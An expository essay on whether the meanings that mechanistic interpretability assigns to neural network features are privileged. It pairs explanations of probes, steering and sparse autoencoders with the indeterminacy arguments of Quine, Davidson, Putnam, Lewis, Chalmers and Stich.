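# Whether the meanings that interpretability assigns to neural network features are privileged over other mappings

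## What a feature label claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks work by studying their internal activity. Researchers find units inside a network, observe when each one becomes active, and label them. For example, they might label one direction as standing for the Golden Gate Bridge and one pattern as marking a sentence as true. Each label assigns a subject matter to a numerical state, but other labels often fit the same observations. Well before the field existed, W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam raised this problem for language, and Stephen Stich raised it for beliefs. Neural networks raise the same question of what, if anything, makes one assignment of meanings better than its rivals.

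### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it produces for a given input is called its activation vector, or its activations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. A vector of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. Each number in the vector belongs to one neuron. A direction in the space combines neurons in fixed proportions, and an activation vector can lie more or less far along it.

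Researchers look at directions because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over its own mixture of neurons.

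*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that some layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual axes matter to the computation. Interpretability researchers call this a "privileged basis". It makes some directions good candidates for carrying meaning. A network could easily have a privileged basis without having a privileged mapping, which would settle what those directions mean.

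A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from the network's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations for inputs with known answers, such as sentences marked true or false, and fits a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activations carry enough information to recover the property. But later layers may never use that information, as Barez and colleagues note.

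To steer a network, researchers change its activations and observe the effect on its output. In the simplest form, they replace the activation vector *h* with *h* + α*v* while the network is running, where *v* is a direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the average activation on one group of inputs minus the average on another.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a chatbot's refusals to show which conclusions different methods support. If a layer's activations correlate with refusing, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher can also conclude that interventions at this layer affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

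### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who trains a probe already has a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a fixed bias vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one from a learned dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is a number, zero or positive, for how active that direction is on this input. The dictionary normally holds more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. A given vector can therefore usually be rewritten in many ways, and training favours sparse rewritings, in which only a few of the fᵢ(x) are nonzero on any one input.

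He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the standard recipe. An encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and typically sets negative results to zero, which gives the activities fᵢ(x). A decoder adds up the weighted directions and the bias to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training then adjusts both so as to lower

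‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

over a very large number of inputs. The first part is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser answer. For their own dictionaries He and colleagues penalise the number of active directions instead of their total strength.

Suppose two neurons have activations x = (2, 2), the bias is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Two units of each of the first two directions reconstruct x with a total strength of 4. The diagonal alone reconstructs it with a strength of about 2.83. The diagonal therefore has a smaller penalty, so the penalty favors one active feature, whereas someone reading the neurons would count two.

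This objective does not refer to bridges, truth or any other subject. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards, by reading the inputs on which the feature is most active and writing down what they seem to have in common. Training again on the same layer can also produce a different dictionary. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether networks are really composed of such features or whether the features are a "convenient post-hoc description".

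### Vehicles, contents and mappings

This literature confusingly uses the word "feature" both for things inside the network, connected by weights, and for things the network detects, such as a cat's whiskers or the colour red. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of both uses from two influential interpretability papers.

Philosophers commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as the lines on a map, a firing pattern in a brain, or a direction in activation space. The content is what that state represents, respectively the territory, a predator, or a bridge. It helps to reserve "feature" for the vehicle, meaning a unit of a network's internal activity, usually a direction, that researchers treat as standing for something. The Golden Gate Bridge is then the proposed content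 of a feature, not a feature itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also uses the distinction to separate two research questions: what contents a model represents, and which internal states carry them. A sparse autoencoder by itself only helps answer the second.

Some feature labels name an object or a property, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", and these are neither true nor false. Others give a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that propositions are the primary bearers of truth and falsity, and that different people can believe or doubt the same proposition.

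A truth condition is how the world must be for something to be true. The University of Idaho's *Meaning and Truth Conditions* applies the idea to sentences. Beliefs have truth conditions too. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief that whales are mammals is true if and only if whales are mammals. "Lyon is the capital of France" has a truth condition even though it is false. A state can also have a proposition as its content without being a belief. Williams and colleagues distinguish believing that the house is on fire from intending to bring that about.

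An interpretation mapping is a function that assigns each internal state a content, which can be an object, a property or a proposition. In 1990, Stich based an argument about the value of true belief on such functions. A feature label is one entry in an interpretation mapping. The number of possible mappings grows quickly with the number of features and labels. Ten features and ten labels already allow ten billion mappings if labels can be reused.

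### Three labels for one unit

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two claims a researcher may make by labelling a unit. The observational claim is that the unit is active on every input in a test set that fits the label, and on no others. The causal claim is that the unit carries the concept from the input to the output, so that replacing its value with the one it has on a different input changes the output to match.

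One of their examples is a neuron with a label about years. An imaginary neuron of the same sort shows how much labels can differ and still satisfy the observational claim. It fires when a language model is given 1996, 2000 or 2004 as text, but not when the model is given 1999 or 2001. Three researchers see these results and propose three different labels.

| Input | Did the unit fire? | Leap year | Summer Olympics year | US presidential election year |
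|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1999 | no | no | no | no |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2001 | no | no | no | no |
| 2004 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | not yet tested | no | yes | yes |

All three labels match all five observations, so accuracy on those observations cannot rank them. The sixth input, 1900, can separate the leap-year label from the other two. The year was not a leap year, because a century year is one only if it is divisible by 400, but Paris hosted the Olympics and the United States held a presidential election. If the unit does not fire on 1900, only the leap-year label still fits. If it fires, the other two still fit, and 1800 could then separate them, since the United States held a presidential election that year and the modern Olympics did not yet exist.

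This is partly an argument for more testing, but the three labels are only the ones somebody happened to think of. Among the 200 years from 1851 to 2050, there are 2¹⁹⁵ sets that include 1996, 2000 and 2004 and leave out 1999 and 2001. Each further test halves that number, but an enormous number remain after any realistic amount of testing. Most of these sets have no name in any language. No test on years could ever separate "leap year" from "year with 366 days", because both pick out exactly the same inputs. Whether those two labels differ in content is a philosophical question.

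### Senses of "privileged"

Suppose one of the researchers insists that "leap year" is the right label, and that the others are mistaken. That could mean several things.

- It is the only mapping that passes the tests. Joshi and colleagues supply the vocabulary here. Hypotheses that the available interactions with a model cannot tell apart form an equivalence class, and identifiability is about whether the evidence singles out an answer or only such a class. After five inputs, the three labels are all in the same class.
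- It follows natural divisions in the world. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, contrasts a car detector with a "car and cat detector". Cars seem to be an important variable behind the data, while cars-and-cats looks like an arbitrary mixture.
- It follows divisions the network itself uses. If later layers draw on the toy unit only when the model is working out the length of February, the leap-year label has a strong claim on this score, however neatly the Olympics fit the firings.
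- It predicts or controls best. A researcher who goes by the label makes fewer wrong guesses about when the unit will fire, or gets the intended change in output more often when steering with it.
- It is the one we find easiest to state. "Leap year" is two words. A list of 47 years with exceptions is not something anyone wants to put on a chart.

These criteria can easily favor different labels. Grouping cars with cats might help a network with some task, and the network's own divisions would then not be natural ones. The label that best predicts when a unit fires might be a long, messy list. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are coherent and reusable inside a network but have no natural human description, and a preference for labels that are easy to state would miss those concepts. The fact that only one mapping passed the tests is also weaker evidence for it if nobody proposed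 serious rivals.

Olah worries about the human bias too, and prefers to define features as the "independent units" into which a network's representation decomposes. That definition relies on the network's own divisions and assumes that such units exist. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and organisms without declaring one level to be the real one, and on their view different ways of dividing up a network can likewise be right for different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. They are discussing the choice of vehicles, but the same argument applies to contents. It works well if we want the label that best predicts or controls the network's behavior, because what counts as best depends on the purpose. It is less satisfying if we want to know which division the network uses in a particular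 computation, because that question at least seems to have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

### Having a content and being justified in assigning one

Disputes about labels often confuse whether a network's states have content at all with whether a researcher has good grounds for attributing a particular content to them. Ordinary examples show the difference. A forester can justifiably infer a tree's age from its rings, but few people would conclude that the tree represents its own age. A diary written in an unbroken cipher has content, although nobody is yet justified in assigning it a particular reading.

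*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) sets a demanding standard for whether a state has content at all. A theory of representation has to explain how a state can have determinate content when all that is obvious is that it has causal or statistical relations to many things. The toy unit's firings correlate with leap years, Olympics and elections, but the correlations alone do not make it about any of them.

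*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives three conditions, drawn from mainstream philosophical theories, for an activation pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, it must influence the network's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the thing. Standard probes provide evidence only that the pattern carries information. Evidence that it influences behaviour requires interventions, such as steering.

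The requirement that misrepresentation be possible complicates even the simple test with 1900. If the unit fires, the observational standard counts this against the label "leap year". But many people wrongly believe that 1900 was a leap year (Excel treats it as one), and a model trained on human writing could have learned the same mistake. In that case "leap year" is the correct label and the firing is an error. If the unit instead represents "Summer Olympics year", the firing is correct. So whether the firing refutes the leap-year label or is an error under it depends on what the unit represents, which the test was meant to establish.

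## Arguments that too many mappings fit, 1960 to 1996

The three researchers with their year neuron are in much the same position as the linguist in W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. Pointing does not settle which of these the word means, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

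Asking questions does not help much either. The linguist could point to the ears, then to the feet, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" favours whole rabbits over parts only if the linguist has correctly translated the words for "is the same as". A rival who reads "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can compensate by translating those words as "belongs with", and both linguists then predict the same answers.

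*A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) sets out Quine's conclusion that the two translation manuals contradict each other, both fit all possible evidence, and there is no fact about which one is right. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. That name suggests there is a fact that nobody can discover, and Quine later admitted that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been better (quoted in Nimtz, 2005). The thesis is therefore about whether words have a determinate content at all, and the linguist's lack of evidence is only the starting point of the argument for it.

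Even if two translation manuals both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and do in observable circumstances, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about which manual is right. Quine reached that conclusion by also holding that only these dispositions settle meaning. Someone who thinks that causal history or the structure of the world also helps to settle meaning can accept that both manuals fit and still reject his conclusion. Most of his critics argued this way.

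Quine made a separate claim about whole sentences, the indeterminacy of translation, and Calvo Garzon complains that readers confuse it with the claim about reference. As a complete utterance, "Gavagai!" is appropriate in the same circumstances whichever translation manual is right, so the rabbit story casts doubt only on what the word refers to. For sentences, Quine relied on the idea that incompatible scientific theories can fit all possible observations. He denied that doubt about words extends to sentences, but Robert Kirk, a later commentator, thinks it does.

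### Davidson's twisted axioms

Donald Davidson wanted to explain how a speaker with a finite brain can understand endlessly many sentences. He proposed that a short list of axioms implies the truth condition of every sentence. *Davidson on reference* (Robert Williams, 2012) illustrates this with a toy language containing the name "Asa", the verb "runs", and the words "not" and "and". One axiom is that "Asa" refers to Asa. Another is that a name followed by "runs" is true if and only if the thing named runs. Together they imply that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs.

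The evidence for such a theory comes from whole sentences. An interpreter notices that people accept "Asa runs" when Asa runs, and looks for axioms that fit. Williams shows how easily strange axioms do the job. Let "Asa" refer to Asa's best friend, who is Beth, and let a name followed by "runs" be true if and only if the thing named is the best friend of someone who runs. "Asa" now refers to Beth, yet "Asa runs" is still true when Asa runs. (The trick fails if Beth is also Carl's best friend, because Carl could then make the sentence true by running while Asa sits down. The general argument uses a one-to-one pairing instead of friendship.)

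Davidson accepted the consequence in 1979. In his example, cited in *Permutations and foster problems* (Williams, 2008), there are no grounds for taking "Londres" to refer to London rather than to Sydney. For Davidson, reference is a device for deriving the truth conditions of sentences, and all schemes that derive the right ones are equally good.

Besides being odd, this view led Davidson to say, to avoid contradicting himself, that each reference scheme belongs to a different language and that "English" picks out a cluster of these languages. Williams asks what would make a speaker's word belong to the London language rather than the Sydney one, given that all the empirical facts are the same for both.

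Others doubt that the twisted axioms really pass Davidson's test. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, points out that a theory of truth is only one part of a larger theory of a person's behaviour, so it is far from obvious that a twisted version would do equally well there. Williams argues that anyone who accepts the twisted axioms because they lead to an equivalent truth condition must apparently also accept that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs and everything is identical with itself. This statement is correct, but hardly anyone would say it gives the meaning of "Asa runs". A stricter standard would exclude both the twisted axioms and this truth condition, but Williams thinks the indeterminacy then reappears earlier, when the interpreter chooses which of two equivalent regularities in people's behaviour to start from.

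### Shuffling the objects

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) and several papers. It needs very little mathematics. Suppose a world has three objects, Paris, Lyon and a cherry, and a language has one name, "Paris", and one predicate, "is a city". A shuffle sends Paris to Lyon, Lyon to the cherry, and the cherry to Paris. Applying this shuffle to what the words pick out makes "Paris" refer to Lyon and "is a city" true of Lyon and the cherry.

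| | Ordinary mapping | Shuffled mapping |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" names | Paris | Lyon |
| "is a city" is true of | Paris, Lyon | Lyon, the cherry |
| "Paris is a city" | true | true |
| "Everything is a city" | false | false |
| "Exactly two things are cities" | true | true |

The general proof covers any number of objects, names and predicates. The ordinary mapping is I. The shuffle, π, sends each object to one object, and exactly one object is sent to each. The shuffled mapping J assigns to each name n the object π(I(n)), and to each predicate P the set of all π(x) for x in I(P). J treats relations such as "is north of" the same way, applying π to both objects in each pair.

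- "n is P" is true under J if and only if π(I(n)) is in J(P). Since π never sends two objects to the same place, this happens exactly when I(n) is in I(P), and so exactly when "n is P" is true under I.
- The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed.
- "Something is P" is true under J if and only if J(P) has a member, and J(P) has a member exactly when I(P) does. "Everything is P" also keeps its truth value, since π reaches every object.
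- For longer sentences, an object x satisfies a condition under I exactly when π(x) satisfies it under J. Building up from short conditions to long ones, every sentence keeps its truth value.

The toy world allows 24 mappings, because "Paris" can name any of three objects and "is a city" can be true of any of eight sets. If "Paris is a city" has to be true, 12 mappings remain. If there also have to be exactly two cities, 6 remain. No further sentence of this language can reduce the number, because shuffling the objects can turn any of the six mappings into any other. A world of ten objects has 3,628,800 shuffles.

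The proof so far covers only truth values in the actual world. If Paris stopped being a city, "Paris is a city" would become false on the ordinary mapping but stay true on the other, where "is a city" applies to a fixed list that includes Lyon and the cherry. Repeating the shuffle for every possible situation removes this difference. In each situation, "is a city" then applies to whatever the shuffle pairs with that situation's cities, so the two mappings agree on truth conditions too. Williams notes that this leaves a gap, because the stand-in might not exist in some situations (there could have been a Paris and no Lyon). But a mapping could pair Paris with a number instead, and numbers, if they exist at all, presumably exist in every situation.

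Putnam also argued, more drastically, against the realist idea that even an ideal scientific theory could be false. David Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) reconstructs the argument. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, relying on words that already have meanings. Suppose that all words get their meanings this way at once, and that the only constraint is that our total theory must come out true. There are then no old words to rely on, and any world with enough things in it can satisfy any consistent theory, so the theory cannot be false.

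Unlike a shuffle, this construction can make false sentences true. For example, a theory containing "Paris is not a city" is true in the toy world if "Paris" names the cherry and nothing else changes. Lewis finds the conclusion so incredible that he thinks some premise must be wrong. Putnam did not accept radical indeterminacy either. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, he meant it as a threat to the realist.

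### Causes, and "just more theory"

People learned the word "Paris" through some connection with Paris, and the cherry played no part in it. An objector can therefore argue that most shuffled mappings fail if reference requires a causal connection of the right kind. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". The objection only adds a sentence to our theory, such as "a name refers to what causes people to use it". A shuffled mapping also reinterprets "causes" and "refers to", so the new sentence stays true even when "Paris" names Lyon.

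Lewis thinks Putnam has misunderstood the causal theorist's proposal, which requires a mapping to pair names with things that really stand in the causal relation to them. A mapping does not meet this requirement just by reinterpreting the words in a sentence about causation so that the sentence is true.

Putnam's side can then ask what "causal relation" refers to in that answer. Lewis concedes that someone who keeps asking this can never lose the debate, because every answer consists of more words. But he thinks the answer may still be correct, and that its words may have determinate reference because of the constraint it describes. He traces the mistake to Putnam's premise that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If reference depends partly on facts that nobody stipulated, those facts constrain it whether or not our theory describes them.

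This is a good reply to "just more theory", but it shows only that an outside constraint could work. Someone still has to specify which causal relation fixes reference. Williams lists what an account would have to cover, including unobservable things, abstract things, and words like "and". Numbers are especially difficult because they do not seem to cause anything. Davidson would have accepted a reduction of reference to causes, but he doubted that anyone would produce one. Lewis thought causal theories work less often than their supporters suppose, and looked for his constraint elsewhere.

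### Natural properties

Lewis holds that any set of things corresponds to a property, even the set that contains only Lyon and the cherry (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Most of these properties interest no one. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argues that a minority are natural, meaning that the things that share them objectively resemble one another. Mass and charge are perfectly natural. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the perfectly natural ones.

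Natural properties are better candidates for what a word means. Green is therefore a better candidate than "grue", Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The correct mapping strikes the best balance between making our theory true and assigning natural referents. In the toy world, both mappings make the same sentences true, but the ordinary one is correct because two cities have more in common than a city and a cherry.

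Williams shows that simplicity can rank mappings only relative to a language. In the example, "Fasa" names whatever the shuffle pairs with Asa, and "fruns" applies to whatever the shuffle pairs with someone who runs. Under the twisted axioms, "Asa" refers to Fasa, and a name followed by "runs" is true if and only if the name's bearer fruns. These axioms are exactly as short as the ordinary ones. Lewis therefore needs one language to be the right one for measuring simplicity, and on Williams's reading, natural properties supply its basic vocabulary. Any preference for feature labels that are short in English faces the same difficulty.

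Lewis's view requires a belief in objective similarities that do not depend on anyone's language or interests. Putnam called this "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists already take themselves to be discovering such properties. That is a fair answer for charge, but defining cats and cities in terms of physics takes long chains of definitions, and Lewis gives no method for measuring them.

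Naturalness does not settle Quine's original case, either. In a footnote, Lewis grants that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible as referents than rabbits, if at all, and he was content with some moderate indeterminacy. The constraint works against a mapping on which cherries count as cities, but it is much weaker against rivals that a competent linguist or interpretability researcher might seriously propose.

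### Radical interpretation and charity

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing yet about what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts could determine the rest. Davidson had asked a narrower question, which was how to work out what Karl's sentences mean and what he believes, given the sentences he accepts as true. Neither the meanings nor the beliefs can be worked out first, since Karl might accept a sentence because of what it means or because he is mistaken about the world.

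Both philosophers rely on a principle of charity. In the crude form of the principle, the interpreter ascribes to Karl, as far as possible, beliefs that agree with the interpreter's own. Lewis prefers to ascribe the beliefs we would have had with Karl's evidence and training, including the mistaken ones. He adds other constraints, for example that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that the rules of his language should be finite and reasonably simple.

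In his 1983 paper Lewis shows why fit with behaviour is not enough without charity. With invented numbers, the argument goes like this. Karl has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in two possible worlds. In the ordinary world, the things Karl never observes are much like the things he does. In the nasty world, everything he never observes is horrible. A sensible interpretation gives Karl 99 percent confidence in the ordinary world, with a desirability of 10, and 1 percent confidence in the nasty one, with a desirability of −100. The expected desirability is

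0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

Swapping the two pairs of numbers makes Karl 99 percent confident in the nasty world, which he now rather likes, with a desirability of 10. The sum is still 8.9. Decisions depend only on sums of this kind, so the perverse interpretation rationalises everything Karl does as well as the original one does.

The principle of charity rules it out, because nobody with Karl's evidence and upbringing would reasonably believe or want such things. But Lewis thinks charity already depends on natural properties. An interpreter presumes that Karl believes emeralds are green rather than grue, and someone has to explain why that presumption is the charitable one.

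Charity can also help with the neuron that fires on 1900. Crude charity favours the label "Summer Olympics year", because under that label the model makes no mistake. The improved version allows for mistakes that the training text would lead a model to make, so it may favour "leap year". This helps only if it is appropriate to treat the model as having beliefs or other states that can be mistaken.

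Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that charity is part of what it means for a state to have content. Suppose that, by definition, a creature has beliefs only if most of them are true. A creature could still have "shmeliefs", which work exactly like beliefs and are true or false in the same conditions, but need not be mostly true. If shmeliefs are possible, then charity follows from how we use the word "belief" and does not help determine which contents a state has. Someone who uses charity to pick a mapping then needs a different defence of it, such as the empirical claim, which may be false, that evolution or training tends to produce true beliefs.

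Charity cannot rule out a shuffle, because a shuffle leaves Karl right and wrong about the same sentences. Lewis had already conceded in 1974 that the truth conditions of sentences do not settle the meanings of the words in them. But he still held that the constraints on interpretation settle beliefs, desires and truth conditions. If someone proved that two different solutions perfectly satisfied every known constraint, he wrote, that would show that a constraint was still missing. He called this his "credo", and it seems to be an article of faith.

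### Rocks, walls and programs

Putnam found a similar problem in the claim that a physical object runs a program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with rules for which state follows which. By this argument, if having a mind just means running the right program, then rocks have minds. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the construction.

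1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. The rock never returns to exactly the same physical state, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. The states it passes through in each interval therefore form seven separate groups, s₁ to s₇.
3. Choose an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
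4. Let A be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let B be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock has now gone through ABABABA.

Other groupings give other automata. John Searle made the point less formally in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address whose argument he repeated in a 1992 book. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. He was more worried that physical states count as symbols only relative to someone who treats them as symbols, which he did not think a tighter definition would change.

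Chalmers replied that a rock implements an automaton only if it would follow the automaton's rules in circumstances that never arose, as well as in those that did. If the rule is that A leads to B, the rock must go to B whenever it is in A. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have sent Putnam's rock into some state outside both groups. The automaton may also have rules for states C and D, which this run never reached, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

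Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument by adding a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the succession of states dependable, and the unused dial settings provide physical states for C and D. An object with both implements every automaton that takes no input. For automata with inputs, adding a memory that records every input gives nearly the same result. With such a memory, a device that always outputs zero would implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and outputs zero either way. So requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough to rule out unwanted mappings.

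Chalmers argues that structure inside the states finally blocks the construction. He describes an automaton whose state is a list of components that can vary independently, with rules for how each component depends on the others. A physical system implements it only if a separate region of the system corresponds to each component and the regions affect one another in the matching way. Faking this would require every region to keep a record of what all the others had been doing. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps.

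Chalmers admits that these enormous fakes remain logically possible, and that he cannot yet state precisely the further condition needed to exclude them. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. That requirement is a serious limitation for neural networks, because the features that interpretability researchers describe often share neurons. But Chalmers also shows that if each component may correspond to an arbitrary pattern across the whole system, the extra structure adds no constraint beyond the weaker requirement.

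*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. It argues that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the sequence of states that a program goes through on one particular run. Chalmers had already accepted roughly this claim. Bishop and Chalmers disagree about whether it matters what a system would have done on other runs.

The looseness in Putnam's construction comes from the mapping. To list the rock states that count as each state of a prime-testing program, someone must first work out what the program does, then assign the results to whatever states the rock happened to be in. The rock provides only states that differ from one another. The list stops at 12:07, so it cannot be used to predict the rock's state at 12:08. Any remedy therefore has to restrict which mappings are allowed. One could follow Lewis and reject "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" as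 unnatural. Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states would suffice, so he relies on causal structure. The question came up again in 2025, when researchers proved that sufficiently flexible mappings can match almost any neural network to almost any algorithm.

### What happens to truth

These arguments differ in what the rival mapping leaves unchanged.

| Argument | What stays the same | Truth values |
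|---|---|---|
| Quine's rival manuals for "gavagai" | When speakers assent and dissent | The same for whole sentences |
| Davidson's twisted axioms and Putnam's shuffle | The truth conditions of every sentence | The same |
| Putnam's argument about ideal theories | The words of the theory | False sentences can become true |
| Lewis's swapped worlds | Fit with evidence and behaviour | Beliefs can change truth value |
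| Putnam's rock and Searle's wall | The sequence of states | None, since the states of an automaton need not be about anything |

Someone who only wants to have true beliefs has no reason to care about a shuffle, because their true beliefs stay true and their plans are just as likely to succeed whichever mapping an interpreter uses. Charity cannot exclude the shuffled mapping and does not need to. The choice of mapping does matter when it makes true beliefs false or false ones true, because it then decides whether a person is right about the world. The alternative mappings that Stephen Stich described in 1990 change truth values in this way.

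## Stich's argument of 1990 and the replies

Stephen Stich came to alternative mappings through psychology. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky, Richard Nisbett and others had run experiments in which bright people reasoned badly, and Stich wondered how people might do better. That depends on what makes one way of reasoning better than another. In chapter 5 of *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich rejected an obvious answer, that the better way produces more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Whether a belief is true depends on which proposition we map it to, and he saw nothing special about the mapping we happen to use.

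*The Fragmentation of Reason* (Stich 1991), a short précis of the book of the same title, presents the question as an offer from a genie. The genie can change how our minds form beliefs but will leave the rest of the world alone. One change on offer would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich expects that most people, once they see clearly what a true belief is, will not find this especially tempting.

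### The argument in steps

Something can be worth having for its own sake (intrinsic value) or because it helps to get something else (instrumental value). Stich argues that for most of us true belief has neither kind of value.

1. Each belief is a state of the believer's brain.
2. Unlike most brain states, a belief has a truth condition. It has one because there is an intuitive way of mapping beliefs to propositions. A belief is true if this intuitive "interpretation function" pairs it with a true proposition.
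3. Many other functions map the same brain states to different propositions. Each of them defines a rival to truth. A belief is TRUE* if a rival function pairs it with a proposition that holds.
4. The intuitive mapping is neither simple nor natural. It relies on many kinds of causal link between concepts and things, and these links have nothing in common except that common sense accepts them.
5. We use this mapping largely because of cultural and historical accident. Nobody compared it with the alternatives and chose it.
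6. So most of us, on reflection, will find nothing intrinsically valuable in having true beliefs rather than TRUE* ones.
7. There is also no good reason to expect true beliefs to serve our goals better than every kind of TRUE* belief. Some rivals are bound to serve them better.

Stich's example is the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water". The intuitive mapping pairs one part of the belief with an ancient Greek sage and another with H₂O. A rival mapping pairs the second part with "H₂O or XYZ", where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that resembles water except in its chemistry. If Thales drank only H₂O, the belief is both true and TRUE*, and if he drank only XYZ, it is false but still TRUE*. Another mapping pairs the first part with a different ancient person, so what Thales drank doesn't affect whether the belief is true under that mapping.

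Miščević (1991), in *Caring About the Truth*, discusses a rival, from the same chapter, that a scholar might actually use. In the example, the man first called Jonah never went near a big fish, and the adventures in the Bible happened to someone named Samues. "Jonah was a Moabite" is about the original Jonah if a name refers to whoever first bore it, and about Samues if a name refers to whoever best fits the stories people tell with it. Stich says that common sense favours the first reading, but he denies that this makes it the better one.

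### How different are the rivals?

Solomon (1994), reviewing *The Fragmentation of Reason*, compares Stich's argument to those of Quine and Putnam. She takes his rival mappings to still respect the causal relations between mental states and the world. If they do, she argues, he has shown only that a true sentence may occasionally count as FALSE*, not that all the true sentences could change places with all the false ones. On her view, we might have to give up the idea that exactly one set of sentences is true, but we could still care about truth.

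Without that restriction, it is easy to create rivals that disagree with truth as much as anyone likes. Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, shows how to create one from any set of beliefs. If every belief in the set is mapped to the proposition that 1 + 1 = 2, and every other belief to the proposition that 1 + 1 = 3, then exactly the beliefs in the set are TRUE*.

Stich needs both modest and drastic rivals to truth. He writes of a "bristling infinity" of functions, which suggests that any function will do, but his examples are mostly modest. Modest rivals are hard to dismiss, but they agree with truth nearly everywhere, so choosing between them makes little difference. Wrenn's recipe produces rivals that disagree drastically with truth, but it gives thousands of different beliefs the same content, and nobody could use it to describe what a person thinks.

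In his précis, and in the passages of chapter 5 that his critics quote, Stich argues that the ordinary mapping has no special standing among the others, and that some of the others would serve us better. He doesn't argue there that most mappings are useless. Most probably are, since most look more like Wrenn's recipe than like the Jonah example, but that would count against Stich. The ordinary mapping is plainly useful for some things, so if hardly any of its rivals are, it has a kind of special standing.

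### Harry's flight

Stich uses an example to show that a rival mapping could serve us better. Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45 a.m., catches it, and dies when the plane crashes. If he had believed that it left later, he would have missed it and lived.

A mistaken belief in a later departure time would have saved Harry. Wrenn describes a mapping that matches the ordinary one except that it swaps the contents of two beliefs about the departure time. Harry's mistaken belief is TRUE* on this mapping, so having TRUE* beliefs would have saved him, even though nearly all of his other TRUE* beliefs are also true. Stich concludes that the instrumental value of true belief is "far from obvious", and that anyone who asserts it needs to argue for it.

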